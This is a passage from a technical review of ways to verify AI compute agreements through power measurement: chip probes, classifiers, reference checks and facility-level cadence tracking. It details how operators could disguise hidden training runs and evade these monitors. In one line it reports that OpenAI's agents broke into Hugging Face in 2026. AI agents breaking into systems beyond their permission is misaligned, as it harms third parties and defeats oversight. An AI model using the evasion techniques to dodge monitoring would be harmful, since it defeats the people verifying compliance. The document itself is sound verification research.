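Suppose the 150 MW site described earlier runs its 89,000 chips for 90 days, or 192 million chip-hours, and honestly declares a training run of 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the verifier assumes that a competent operator reaches 50% of peak speed, the declared run accounts for only 156 million chip-hours. About a fifth of the chip-hours seems to be missing, but only because the operator reached 40% of peak speed. If the verifier assumes 40% instead, an operator that secretly reaches 50% can use about a fifth of its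 chip-hours for something else. Baker and colleagues would set the assumed efficiency high enough to prevent such cheating and help less efficient operators reach it.

The second method has a similar difficulty. Engineers often have chips repeat calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If a verifier allows for the extra operations, a dishonest operator could hide other work among them, but banning repeated calculations would make honest training less efficient. The third method might detect some of the hidden work, though Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might finish a declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its expected pattern.

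None of these methods shows that the declared jobs are real. To check that, Baker and colleagues propose that a secure cluster trusted by both sides repeat randomly chosen parts of each job and compare the results. The cluster would need the operator's code, data and saved versions of the model, though it would report little more than whether the job passed. The layer that includes the power sensors therefore needs access to a lab's secrets, even though the sensors themselves do not.

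### Matching activity to approved signatures

Scher and Thiergart consider whether a verifier could do without most of this access and classify a site's work from outside measurements, such as power draw and network traffic. They think a state could often defeat this, for example by making its training 20% slower so that it looked like inference. They want verification to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long, which is far more than a 20% slowdown.

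Scher and Thiergart propose giving the inspector access to the code for a short time. The inspector reads it while the chips do an approved job, such as serving a particular model, and records their power draw. Afterwards the inspector monitors only the power, and asks to see the code again if the readings move too far from the recording or the operator changes its software substantially. This is harder to evade than a general test for training, because hidden work has to resemble the specific job that was approved. They think states could have the method ready in under two years, but are unsure how stable the power signatures would be over time or whether inspectors could know that they had seen the true code.

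Kimpson (2026) tested the idea on a single NVIDIA H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The check detected almost all the hidden training when the recordings covered every approved job and contained nothing else. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the verifier was making the recordings, the check could later miss such training with no sign that it had failed. The verifier therefore has to trust the operator while making the recordings. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier instead record approved jobs on its own hardware, where the operator can't interfere, but the recordings must then also be accurate for the operator's chips.

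Both groups treat power as one of several measures, and not the main one. Baker and colleagues consider merely telling training from inference a supplementary check, because it can't enforce a rule against a specific kind of training. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128, than about measuring power. Chips that serve a text model send little data outside their group, while chips training one large model together normally have to exchange gradients between groups. Inspectors and cameras could check the cabling without seeing any code. If states needed verification soon, limiting connections looks like a better main safeguard than metering power, but the two methods would fail in different ways, so they are worth combining.

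### The pauses of 2026

Baker and colleagues list "halts" among the rules that an agreement might contain. A developer would stop developing a model, or deploying it at scale, while it posed unmanageable security risks. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 were similar, in that they stopped some kinds of work and let others continue:

- After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company said on August 18 that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and its successes are rewarded. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28.
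- Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, says that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices, for several weeks. It also halted external cybersecurity evaluations.
- In late September, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI. It covered the company's other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as inference in which those models use tools. OpenAI said that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

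The companies themselves supplied these dates, and a power meter would have done little to confirm them. A lab that pauses one kind of training has a strong incentive to give the free chips other work, so the site's total power might hardly change. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognize than ordinary training, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, which is inference. If OpenAI's largest run had not yet begun, there was no drop in power to observe, only a possible rise after August 28. Anthropic's higher-risk environments differ from ordinary ones in their software, so the same chips could have switched between them without any change that a meter on the building would detect.

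The September pause was broad enough that it might have noticeably reduced the load. But to detect it, an outsider would have needed to know which sites ran OpenAI's most capable models and what else those sites were doing. A meter could not have shown whether the remaining inference used tools.

Someone inside the company could check such a pause more easily. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator with access to the job schedule could see whether a run had stopped, and power data would be a useful check on the schedule. If the schedule showed that a 50 MW job had ended on a certain day, the site's load should have dropped by about 50 MW, unless another job had started.

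States that wanted to verify a pause mainly from power readings would have to agree to a much blunter restriction, such as turning off whole buildings. The more work a pause allows, the more the verifier has to see inside the site.

### What the sceptics doubt

The pauses illustrate a general objection that a power reading can show when work happens but not its purpose. Kimpson and colleagues, who favor power metering, accept that a meter on the whole facility detects a regular cycle and that other loads with a similar cycle can trigger it. A medical model and a banned military model might produce the same trace. The objection will become more serious if dangerous work stops requiring large training runs. Scher and Thiergart expect better algorithms to reduce the computation such runs need, and substantial danger to come from inference and from further training of existing models.

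Proponents answer that readings only have to be good enough for inspectors to decide where to look. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and in extreme cases demand that the operator turn off its chips during the investigation. This seems right if the meter raises few false alarms. If false alarms were common, states would soon tire of the inspections, and an operator could dismiss a real violation as another false alarm.

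Distributed training is a harder problem. A developer trains one model at many sites, which send each other updates over long-distance links. This is often less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that a state would avoid a method just because companies now find it more expensive. They expect violators would spread their work widely under a ban on large training runs. The 89,000 chips in the earlier example could be divided among 18 sites of about 5,000 chips. Each site would need only 7 MW for its computing equipment, which is too little to identify it as an AI site.

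Splitting a training run across sites does not necessarily erase its signature, since the chips within each site would still work in step. The main difficulty is metering every site. Scher and Thiergart think that an agreement might have to cover data centers with only hundreds or a few thousand chips, which would make verification much more expensive. The verifier would also have to add up the computation across sites, since each could stay under the limit while the whole run exceeded it. Baker and colleagues think that if developers could train dangerous models on thousands of consumer devices, only the verification layers that rely on people would still work.

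States may also refuse the access needed for the most accurate readings. A sensor on each chip would give the smallest errors, but would require producing and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Matching work to approved signatures also requires repeated access to code, which Scher and Thiergart say could be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is some precedent for sharing information this sensitive. They add that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, but this helps only if the state has already accepted the inspections.

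### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions that measurements and experiments could help to answer:

- How much of the signature survives away from the chip? If a meter at the edge of the site can detect training reliably, states can avoid the most intrusive inspections.
- How much computation can a reading bound? Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors will miss a small undeclared share of a site's work. That may be tolerable early in an agreement, but less so as dangerous models come to need less computation.
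- What does masking cost? A penalty of 20% would not stop a determined state, while one that multiplied the cost of training many times over might.
- Can secrecy and inspection coexist? A lab that smooths its power draw to frustrate spies may also remove the evidence that an inspector needs, unless the inspector can measure the load before the smoothing takes place.

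## Telling training from other work with sensors at the chip

A sensor on a single chip gives the clearest physical evidence of what that chip is doing, because the reading isn't mixed with signals from cooling, storage or neighboring jobs. Three studies tested how well such readings separate training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) used measurements that NVIDIA's chips already take of themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cable of one H200. Kimpson (November 2026) used the same type of probe to check a chip's activity against recordings of permitted work.

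| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine counters built into the chip | Current probe on the power cable | Current probe on the power cable |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips in a server | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs | 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
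| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | All 188 scored episodes of hidden training found |

### What training looks like from one chip

A chip under heavy load may not be training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of work other than training on an H100. In 101 of them, the chip did about as much arithmetic per byte of data moved as it does in training. Their classifier therefore separates training from inference by how the readings rise, fall and repeat, and ignores absolute levels of power and memory use.

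Gargiulo and Kulp's faster probe can distinguish the steps within an iteration. A chip working alone has no gradients to exchange, so its current shows no dip from waiting for the network. The most recognizable step is the parameter update, which follows the backward pass. The chip reads the parameters from memory, changes each one slightly and writes them back. This takes little arithmetic, so memory speed limits the chip and its current briefly falls. Inference doesn't change the parameters, so it has no such step.

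To find the update, Gargiulo and Kulp calculate the strength of the current signal over each half-millisecond and then measure the deepest dip in a five-second recording:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average strength ÷ median strength)

The forward and backward passes alone give a dip depth near 0. In the hardest-to-detect disguised training, the median depth was still about 0.68. Idle chips can produce deep dips too, so the test also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be below 10 kHz. This helps exclude idle chips because higher-frequency noise dominates their signal.

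The probe doesn't need to be especially fast, since nearly all of the signal lies below 20 kHz and accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second. But a meter that averages over a second would lose most of this evidence, because a 20-millisecond dip can lower a one-second average by at most 2%.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that energy use can help distinguish training from inference. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text. They suggest that this difference will matter more as operators learn to disguise other features. But the counters don't show how much text the chip processed. Unless the operator declares the amount and the verifier can check it, a verifier who sees a high energy total can't tell whether the chip trained on some text or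 ran inference on about three times as much.

### Classifiers and reference checks

Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, built classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples which features distinguish training from other work. Both used random forests, in which hundreds of simple decision trees vote on each reading.

Rahman and Tajdari's examples came from 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. The 98.2% accuracy is for runs the classifier had not learned from. About half of the training runs were disguised, and the classifier caught 98.9% of the training with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, a verifier watching 1,000 chips doing only permitted work would see about 30 flagged at any time. Combining readings over time would remove many of these false alarms,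 unless most came from a few kinds of permitted work that resemble training.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work. Training on a variety of GPUs was important, because classifiers trained on only one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-center chips.

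Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on, whereas labeling everything as training would have been 55% accurate. Each model used the same batch size for training and inference, which made the comparison fairly strict. But the inference runs only processed prompts, while a working server also generates text, which loads a chip differently.

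Kimpson's reference check is a version of Scher and Thiergart's proposal to compare power draw with recordings of approved work, so it needs no examples of training. An isolation forest algorithm scores how unusual each new five-second reading is compared with the recordings. The verifier sets a threshold so that 95% of a separate set of permitted readings score below it. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive readings score above the threshold.

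Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within permitted inference, and scored the 188 that the recordings captured in full. The check detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases the alarm was already on when the episode began, so the check raised a new alarm for only 141. Kimpson counted the other 47 as detections because the gaps between episodes in those recordings triggered few flags.

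The test is only weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only 28.5 minutes. There were no alarms in that time, but it is too short to statistically rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour during text generation. The test day also included no permitted work that consisted of reading prompts.

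Kimpson also built a classifier from recordings of the same chip. Like the reference check, it found all 188 episodes, and it raised three false alarms during the 28.5 minutes of text generation. The reference check's main advantage is therefore that it needs no examples of the forbidden work.

A classifier built on one chip or workload can fail on another. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from their data and applied them to his own recordings. The one that had learned from examples of disguised training labelled all the permitted prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it but missed one hidden training run entirely. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's version of their method reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings.

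A classifier's alarm means that the work resembles training, while a reference check's alarm means only that the work differs from what the operator declared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the reference check was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier raised no alarm. The reference check also flagged a run that performed training steps but discarded every update, so its alarm does not prove that anyone trained a model.

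A reference check therefore suits an agreement under which operators must declare all their work. The check would need more reference recordings as that work became more varied. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the check flagged all prompt reading. A company serving dozens of models might need recordings of each one, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with that many models.

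### Detection under disguise

Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the classifier. They tried 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. For disguises it had not seen, average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% after including those designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. (Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2%, which is actually the accuracy across the whole collection.)

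Disguises designed with inside knowledge were the hardest to catch. Some evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time when first used. After the classifier had learned from other disguises of this type, it caught 43–87% of the ones it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has a structural advantage. That seems too optimistic for a dispute between states. The classifier improved only after its designers obtained examples of the latest disguise, and a state that had found a good disguise would not share it.

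Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on each of four disguises after it had learned from examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding the test for the parameter update raised that to 98–100%. But they designed this test after seeing which disguise defeated the classifier, so it may do less well against a new disguise. It also added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to set its threshold.

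In the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, the disguises cut throughput by 28–69%, so the same amount of training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. This would be expensive for a company, but Scher and Thiergart judge that states could afford a 20% increase in the cost of training, and a determined state might accept the larger increases from these disguises too. A verifier therefore has to rely mainly on detecting the training rather than on making it unaffordable.

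Kimpson's reference check flagged at least 99.9% of readings under every disguise he tried. But he had not adapted any of them to his detector, and he left out the one that had caused the most trouble in the earlier studies. The margin was also thin. Permitted work had unusualness scores of 0.39 to 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored 0.66 to 0.71. The ranges overlapped only in the first few seconds of the text-generation runs, but an operator who could slightly lower the scores of hidden work might get them below the threshold.

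### Whose measurements to trust

The chips already have built-in counters, and reading them does not noticeably slow the work. But the operator's software reads them, so an operator who controls that software could report invented values or replay old readings from permitted work. Improving the classifier would not help, because it would be analyzing false data.

Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on protections that they did not build. The counters need a path to the monitoring program that the operator can't alter, the hardware must digitally sign each reading, and the chip must prove that the monitoring program is genuine. These requirements are essential when a state monitors another state's data centers. They matter less when a cloud company monitors its customers, since a customer who rents a chip does not normally control the software that reads the counters.

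Such protections have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. Even counters that haven't been tampered with may be imprecise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's documentation states the accuracy of power readings (±5%) for only two old generations of chips.

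*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a way to measure chip use when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the server. The method infers activity from how long computations and memory accesses take, because those times change when other work competes for the chip. It could help show that a chip is busy, but it is still exploratory.

An external probe avoids the problem of false reports because the operator's software can't reach it, as with the supply meter discussed earlier. In both current studies, the probe is a coil around the cable that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. Short of tampering with the probe, the operator can change its readings only by changing the computation. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that preventing tampering would require continuous on-site monitoring.

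The probe also provides less information than the counters. It doesn't register steady current, so it can't measure the total energy that Rahman and Tajdari hope to rely on. In Kimpson's setup, it missed the current the chip drew through its slot on the circuit board.

Using both kinds of sensor would make deception harder. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's own power reading with that of a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts. Some disguises raised this to 180–230 watts by making the main processor work hard, and the GPU's counters did not show this extra load.

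### When the reference recording is wrong

A reference check can fail without anyone cheating. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the detector what permitted work looks like and another to set the threshold. If inspectors accidentally leave idle chips out of both sets, idle time looks unfamiliar and sets off the alarm. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, so a verifier would soon notice the mistake.

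The verifier gets no sign of the failure if idle time is missing only from the first set. The detector still gives idle readings high scores because they are unlike that set, but those scores now help to set the threshold, which rises until most idle readings pass. In Kimpson's test, it rose from 0.569 to 0.786. All 188 episodes of hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the check missed them. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so to the verifier it would have looked like a working monitor at a compliant site.

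Kimpson's remedy is to run training that the verifier knows about and check whether the monitor flags it. This test exposed the fault just described. The monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training, compared with 100% when working properly.

Other faults can pass the same test. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden run completely but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Ordinary training looked so unlike the permitted work that it stayed above the raised threshold, while the hidden run had been only slightly above the original one. When the recordings used to teach the detector included training, the monitor could instead stop detecting one kind of training while still flagging another.

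The verifier therefore needs several kinds of test training, including some that closely resembles permitted work. To prepare these tests, it has to anticipate how an operator might hide training, which the reference check was supposed to make unnecessary. The more direct safeguard is for inspectors to make sure no training takes place while they record the reference. They would also have to record on several days, because a reference made from about four minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

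### From one server to a data center

None of these experiments resembled a frontier training run. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and the largest that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion. All the tests used NVIDIA chips, so the results may not carry over to chips designed by Google, Amazon or Huawei. The operators in the tests were researchers with limited time rather than states with large budgets.

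Training could be easier to detect when it uses more chips, because chips that share a job have to exchange data, which gives the operator more to conceal. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips in one server, even when it had not been trained on the disguise. However, Rahman and Tajdari did not test training across several servers, and their multi-chip tests did not include disguises designed with inside knowledge.

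Access is probably the larger obstacle. The 150 MW site in the earlier examples has about 89,000 chips, and monitoring them all would require a probe for each one. Kimpson did not test whether one probe could cover several chips. A verifier could instead monitor a random sample. If a hidden run used a tenth of the chips, a sample of 50 would include at least one chip from the run 99.5% of the time. But the operator decides which chips do which jobs and could keep hidden work off the chips with probes. To conceal which chips have probes, the verifier might have to fit identical sealed housings to all of them and put probes in only some.

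Even then, inspectors would need access to the inside of another state's servers. A meter on the site's main power supply would require much less access, but the brief updates on individual chips would be hard to detect there. Kimpson and colleagues therefore look instead for the rhythm of training iterations, which all the chips in a run share.

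## Finding a training run with a power meter at the facility

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could distinguish a site that is secretly training from one that runs only its declared inference. The verifier would look for the iteration cadence in five minutes of readings from one meter on the site's main power supply. The researchers had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one.

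### The simulated site

The training load comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, which models it to test whether data centers could set off grid oscillations. Power stays high for 55–80% of each iteration before the 30% dip mentioned earlier. Each run has its own base frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and individual iterations typically deviate from it by about 10%.

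Ko and Zhu took these values from grid-monitoring reports and published measurements of GPUs. Some fit the purpose better than others. The 10%, for example, comes from a study of how unevenly GPUs are used in large systems, not from the timing of large training runs, so real iterations may be more or less regular than those in the model.

One large training run takes 90% of the simulated site's computing power, four smaller runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. Ko and Zhu call this split an educated estimate, based partly on talks with data-center developers. In the honest version of the site, inference replaces the large run and the eight small jobs stay. The detector therefore has to pick out one strong rhythm among several weak ones.

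Ko and Zhu left out inference because they expected it to run on separate, lower-power infrastructure, so Kimpson and colleagues had to model it themselves. They represent text generation as random fluctuations at frequencies from 0.1 to 4 Hz, vary the strength of these fluctuations over several seconds, and add short bursts for processing new prompts. They deliberately made the fluctuations large, so that the inference signal has more power than the training signal in the frequency range the detector uses. Power use at a real site with many independent servers would probably fluctuate less.

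### Why the line wanders

A power spectrum splits a series of readings into cycles of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. A perfectly regular run at one iteration a second would appear as a narrow peak, called a line, at 1 Hz. Random variation in how long iterations take makes the line wider. With deviations of 10%, it is about 0.06 Hz wide but still centered at 1 Hz.

Persistent slowdowns shift the line's center frequency. If a congested network link cuts throughput by 20% for ten minutes, a line at 1 Hz moves to 0.8 Hz for that time. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study of a production cluster in which such slowdowns lasted for a whole job, and Meta's finding that temperature changes throughput by 1–2% over a day. They therefore added a random drift to Ko and Zhu's model. The cadence drifts from its starting value, tends to return to it, and stays similar for about 50 iterations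 at a time. No measurement establishes the size of the drift, so they tried values from zero to 1.5 Hz.

Drift is a serious problem for a test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency. When the signal's frequency changes during the recording, its energy spreads over many frequencies and no single peak stands out.

### Following the line

Kimpson and colleagues use a method called Viterbi tracking, which comes from passive sonar and which physicists also use to search for gravitational waves. The tracker cuts the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before. In every frame it measures the power in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then gives each bin a contrast:

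contrast = ln(power in the bin ÷ median power of all the bins in that frame)

A contrast of 0 means a value at the frame's median, and a contrast of 2 means about 7.4 times the median. Because each value is compared only with others in the same frame, a gradual rise in the site's total load doesn't look like a line.

A path picks one bin in each frame. It earns the contrast of every bin it passes through and pays a charge for every bin it moves up or down between frames. The tracker's score is that of the best possible path, averaged over the frames:

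V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(j, k_j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Here N is the number of frames, k_j is the path's bin in frame j, L(j, k_j) is that bin's contrast, and λ is the penalty for moving by one bin, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1.

A small example has three frames and three bins, with a line that moves up by one bin each time:

| | Bin A | Bin B | Bin C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
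| Frame 2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The values along the path A–B–C add up to 2.0 + 1.9 + 2.1 = 6.0. Subtracting 2 for its two moves gives a score of (6.0 − 2) ÷ 3 = 1.33. The best path with no moves stays in bin B and scores (0.3 + 1.9 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.83.

The penalty for moving between bins is necessary because every frame has a strongest bin, even if only by chance. Without the penalty, a path could jump to the strongest bin every time, and random noise would score well. The penalty lowers noise scores because a path through noise must either jump often or include weak bins. In one simulated inference recording, the best path scored 0.73, while an alarm required about 0.91. The penalty has little effect on the score of a real slowdown. If the line jumps three bins once, the penalty is 3, which lowers the average over 36 frames by 0.08.

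There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but the computer doesn't have to try them all. It works through the frames in order and, for each bin, keeps only the best path that ends there.

### Detection rates

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of honest recordings would exceed it. The tracker detected all the training runs at drifts of up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift they tried. A simpler test, which looks for the highest peak in the whole recording's spectrum, detected 98% of runs without drift, 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz.

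They also calculated how well a nearly ideal test would do if it knew the average spectrum of both kinds of site. It detected every run at every drift. The tracker therefore misses very little, but the ideal test's result is perfect partly because the simulation clearly separates training from inference by giving only training a strong line.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high to justify acting on a single recording. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an honest site would produce about three false alarms a day. The rate is also a rough estimate, based on two false alarms in 200 simulated recordings.

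To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues keep a running total of the evidence. They compare each new recording with 5,000 simulated recordings of permitted work and calculate *p*, roughly the share that score at least as high. They multiply the running total by 1/(2√*p*) and raise an alarm when it passes 1,000. If a recording outscores all 5,000, *p* is about 0.0002 and the total is multiplied by about 35, so two in a row trigger an alarm after ten minutes. The factor is below 1 three times out of four for permitted work, and the total tends to shrink.

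In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, this rule raised three false alarms, which is consistent with the intended rate of 0.1%. In theory, the rate holds however long the verifier watches, but only if an honest site's score in one recording is independent of its score in the next. A regular background job that ran for weeks could break that assumption.

### The meter this requires

The averaging formula given earlier, |sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|, shows how much of a cycle's amplitude survives in a meter's readings. Across the range of training cadences in the model, it gives:

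| Averaging window | Cadence of 0.5 Hz | Cadence of 1 Hz | Cadence of 1.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 s | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 s | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 s | 0.64 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share first reaches zero at *f* = 1/τ, where the window covers exactly one cycle and the high and low phases average out. To keep that zero above 1.7 Hz, the top of the tracker's range, the window must be shorter than 1 ÷ 1.7 = 0.59 seconds. Consistent with this limit, Kimpson and colleagues found in simulation that the tracker detected 94% of runs with a half-second window and 32% with a one-second window.

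The meter also has to report often enough. Capturing a cycle normally takes more than two readings per cycle, so covering frequencies up to 1.7 Hz would take at least 3.4 readings a second. The tracker still worked with two readings a second. At that rate, a 1.3 Hz cycle produces the same readings as a 0.7 Hz one, so the line appears at the wrong frequency but stays within the tracker's range. A meter that filters out fast cycles before sampling to prevent this error would remove the line, so it would need the full 3.4 readings a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

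The meter's precision matters much less than how often it takes readings, because the simulated inference load was about 10,000 times as strong as the meter's noise in the search range. A verifier who is buying a new meter anyway has little reason to choose one with the minimum reading rate. Kimpson and colleagues ran most of their tests at 20 readings a second.

The meters already on site may be far too slow. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a trial in which a data center adjusted its demand to help the grid. The rack meters there supplied readings every 20 seconds or every minute, which is too infrequent for any analysis to recover a one-second cycle.

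The cadence must also remain detectable after passing through the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter. Server power supplies spread a sudden change over roughly 50 milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of the evidence behind models of data-center demand. That would hardly affect a one-second cycle. But if some part of that equipment suppressed nearly all variation around 1.0–1.2 Hz, the tracker would find only 45–63% of runs. Batteries in front of the meter could remove the signal altogether.

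### When the operator hides the run

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to disguise training, assuming the operator knows exactly how the detector works. Seven of them hid at most 24% of five-minute recordings from the tracker. The strongest, which varies the amount of work in each iteration, hid 73%. Over a full day, the running total still caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

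In a small test, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters. The disguised run needed 93% more computation than an undisguised run to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings for it. Nobody knows whether the penalty would be similar for a frontier model. If it were, it would still be much smaller than the hundredfold penalty that Scher and Thiergart gave as an example of what verification should impose.

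The 87% detection rate probably overstates how well a verifier would do. The simulation picked each run's cadence at random, and the disguise worked best between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz, where about 80 of the 200 runs would have fallen. If all 26 undetected runs were in that range, about a third of the runs there went undetected. An operator who knew this could choose such a cadence. Watching for longer would not help much, because for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not build up over time. Kimpson and colleagues also tested each disguise separately, so combining two might work better.

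### How far to trust the simulation

All of these rates come from synthetic recordings. The training half of the model has some support. Ko and Zhu report that their load profiles look similar to public traces from Google Cloud and to measurements of server racks, and that researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta found the profiles consistent with their own experience. They could not compare the profiles numerically with data from a whole site, because companies keep such data private.

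Measurements support the view that the line comes from many chips working in step. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, the cadence changed the power by only about 0.4%. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares six recordings of fine-tuning on single servers with one recording of a rack of several H100 servers working together. Cycles between 0.2 and 1 Hz made up less than 4% of the variation in the single servers' power and 30% in the rack's. The rack recording lasts only 152 seconds and gives relative values, so it confirms the signal's frequency range but not its size.

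Cheerla also describes one record from the grid. In a year of measurements by Dominion, a utility that serves Northern Virginia's data centers, engineers found a cycle of about 0.40 Hz. They first took it for an instability in the grid, but it came from a data-center workload. That frequency is within the tracker's range but below the cadences of training runs in the model, which start at 0.5 Hz. Cheerla does not say whether the workload was training.

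Some honest runs may be too slow for the tracker. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* assumes that iterations take one to ten seconds, or 0.1–1 Hz. Any run with iterations longer than 3.3 seconds falls below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. The verifier could lower this limit but would need longer frames, since a 16-second frame holds only 1.6 cycles at 0.1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues argue that deliberately slowing the cadence requires larger batches, which eventually makes training less efficient. That discourages evasion, but it doesn't help the verifier detect a very large model whose iterations are slow anyway.

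Small hidden runs are another gap. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the computing power to as little as 20%, and the tracker still raised an alarm every time. But they gave the freed power to other training and fine-tuning jobs, which have lines of their own. In a separate test, where unrelated work took half the load, their classifiers caught every run. They did not report a test of a hidden run that used a tenth of a site otherwise busy with inference, which would be much harder to detect.

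The inference half of the model is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues never compared it with measurements of inference. Its central assumption is that inference has no regular rhythm. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that AI causes, also describes the variation in inference as random rather than a result of scheduling.

*LLM-PowerTrace* describes an exception, in which test software kept a fixed number of requests running on a server. The requests started together and finished at about the same time, so the power rose and fell in a regular cycle roughly as long as one request. If a server took 10 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word) and each answer had 128 tokens, the cycle would last about 1.3 seconds, giving a frequency of 0.8 Hz, in the middle of the tracker's range. Longer answers would make the cycle slower, and requests that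 arrive at random would blur it. Many servers would also have to run their cycles in sync for the pattern to show in a site's total power. The risk is therefore greatest for bulk jobs, such as running a model on a large set of test questions.

Researchers could narrow this gap without access to a frontier site. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) presents a method that models inference power from server measurements and combines many modeled servers to estimate the load of a whole facility. Running the tracker on these loads would show whether the 1% false-alarm rate still holds. Kimpson and colleagues also plan to use an external meter to measure a training job on many GPUs, but they do not yet have the hardware.

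### Regular loads that are not training

The tracker detects a regular rhythm in the power, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model:

- a training loop that throws away every update
- a loop that computes gradients and never applies them
- a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI
- a power controller that oscillates
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

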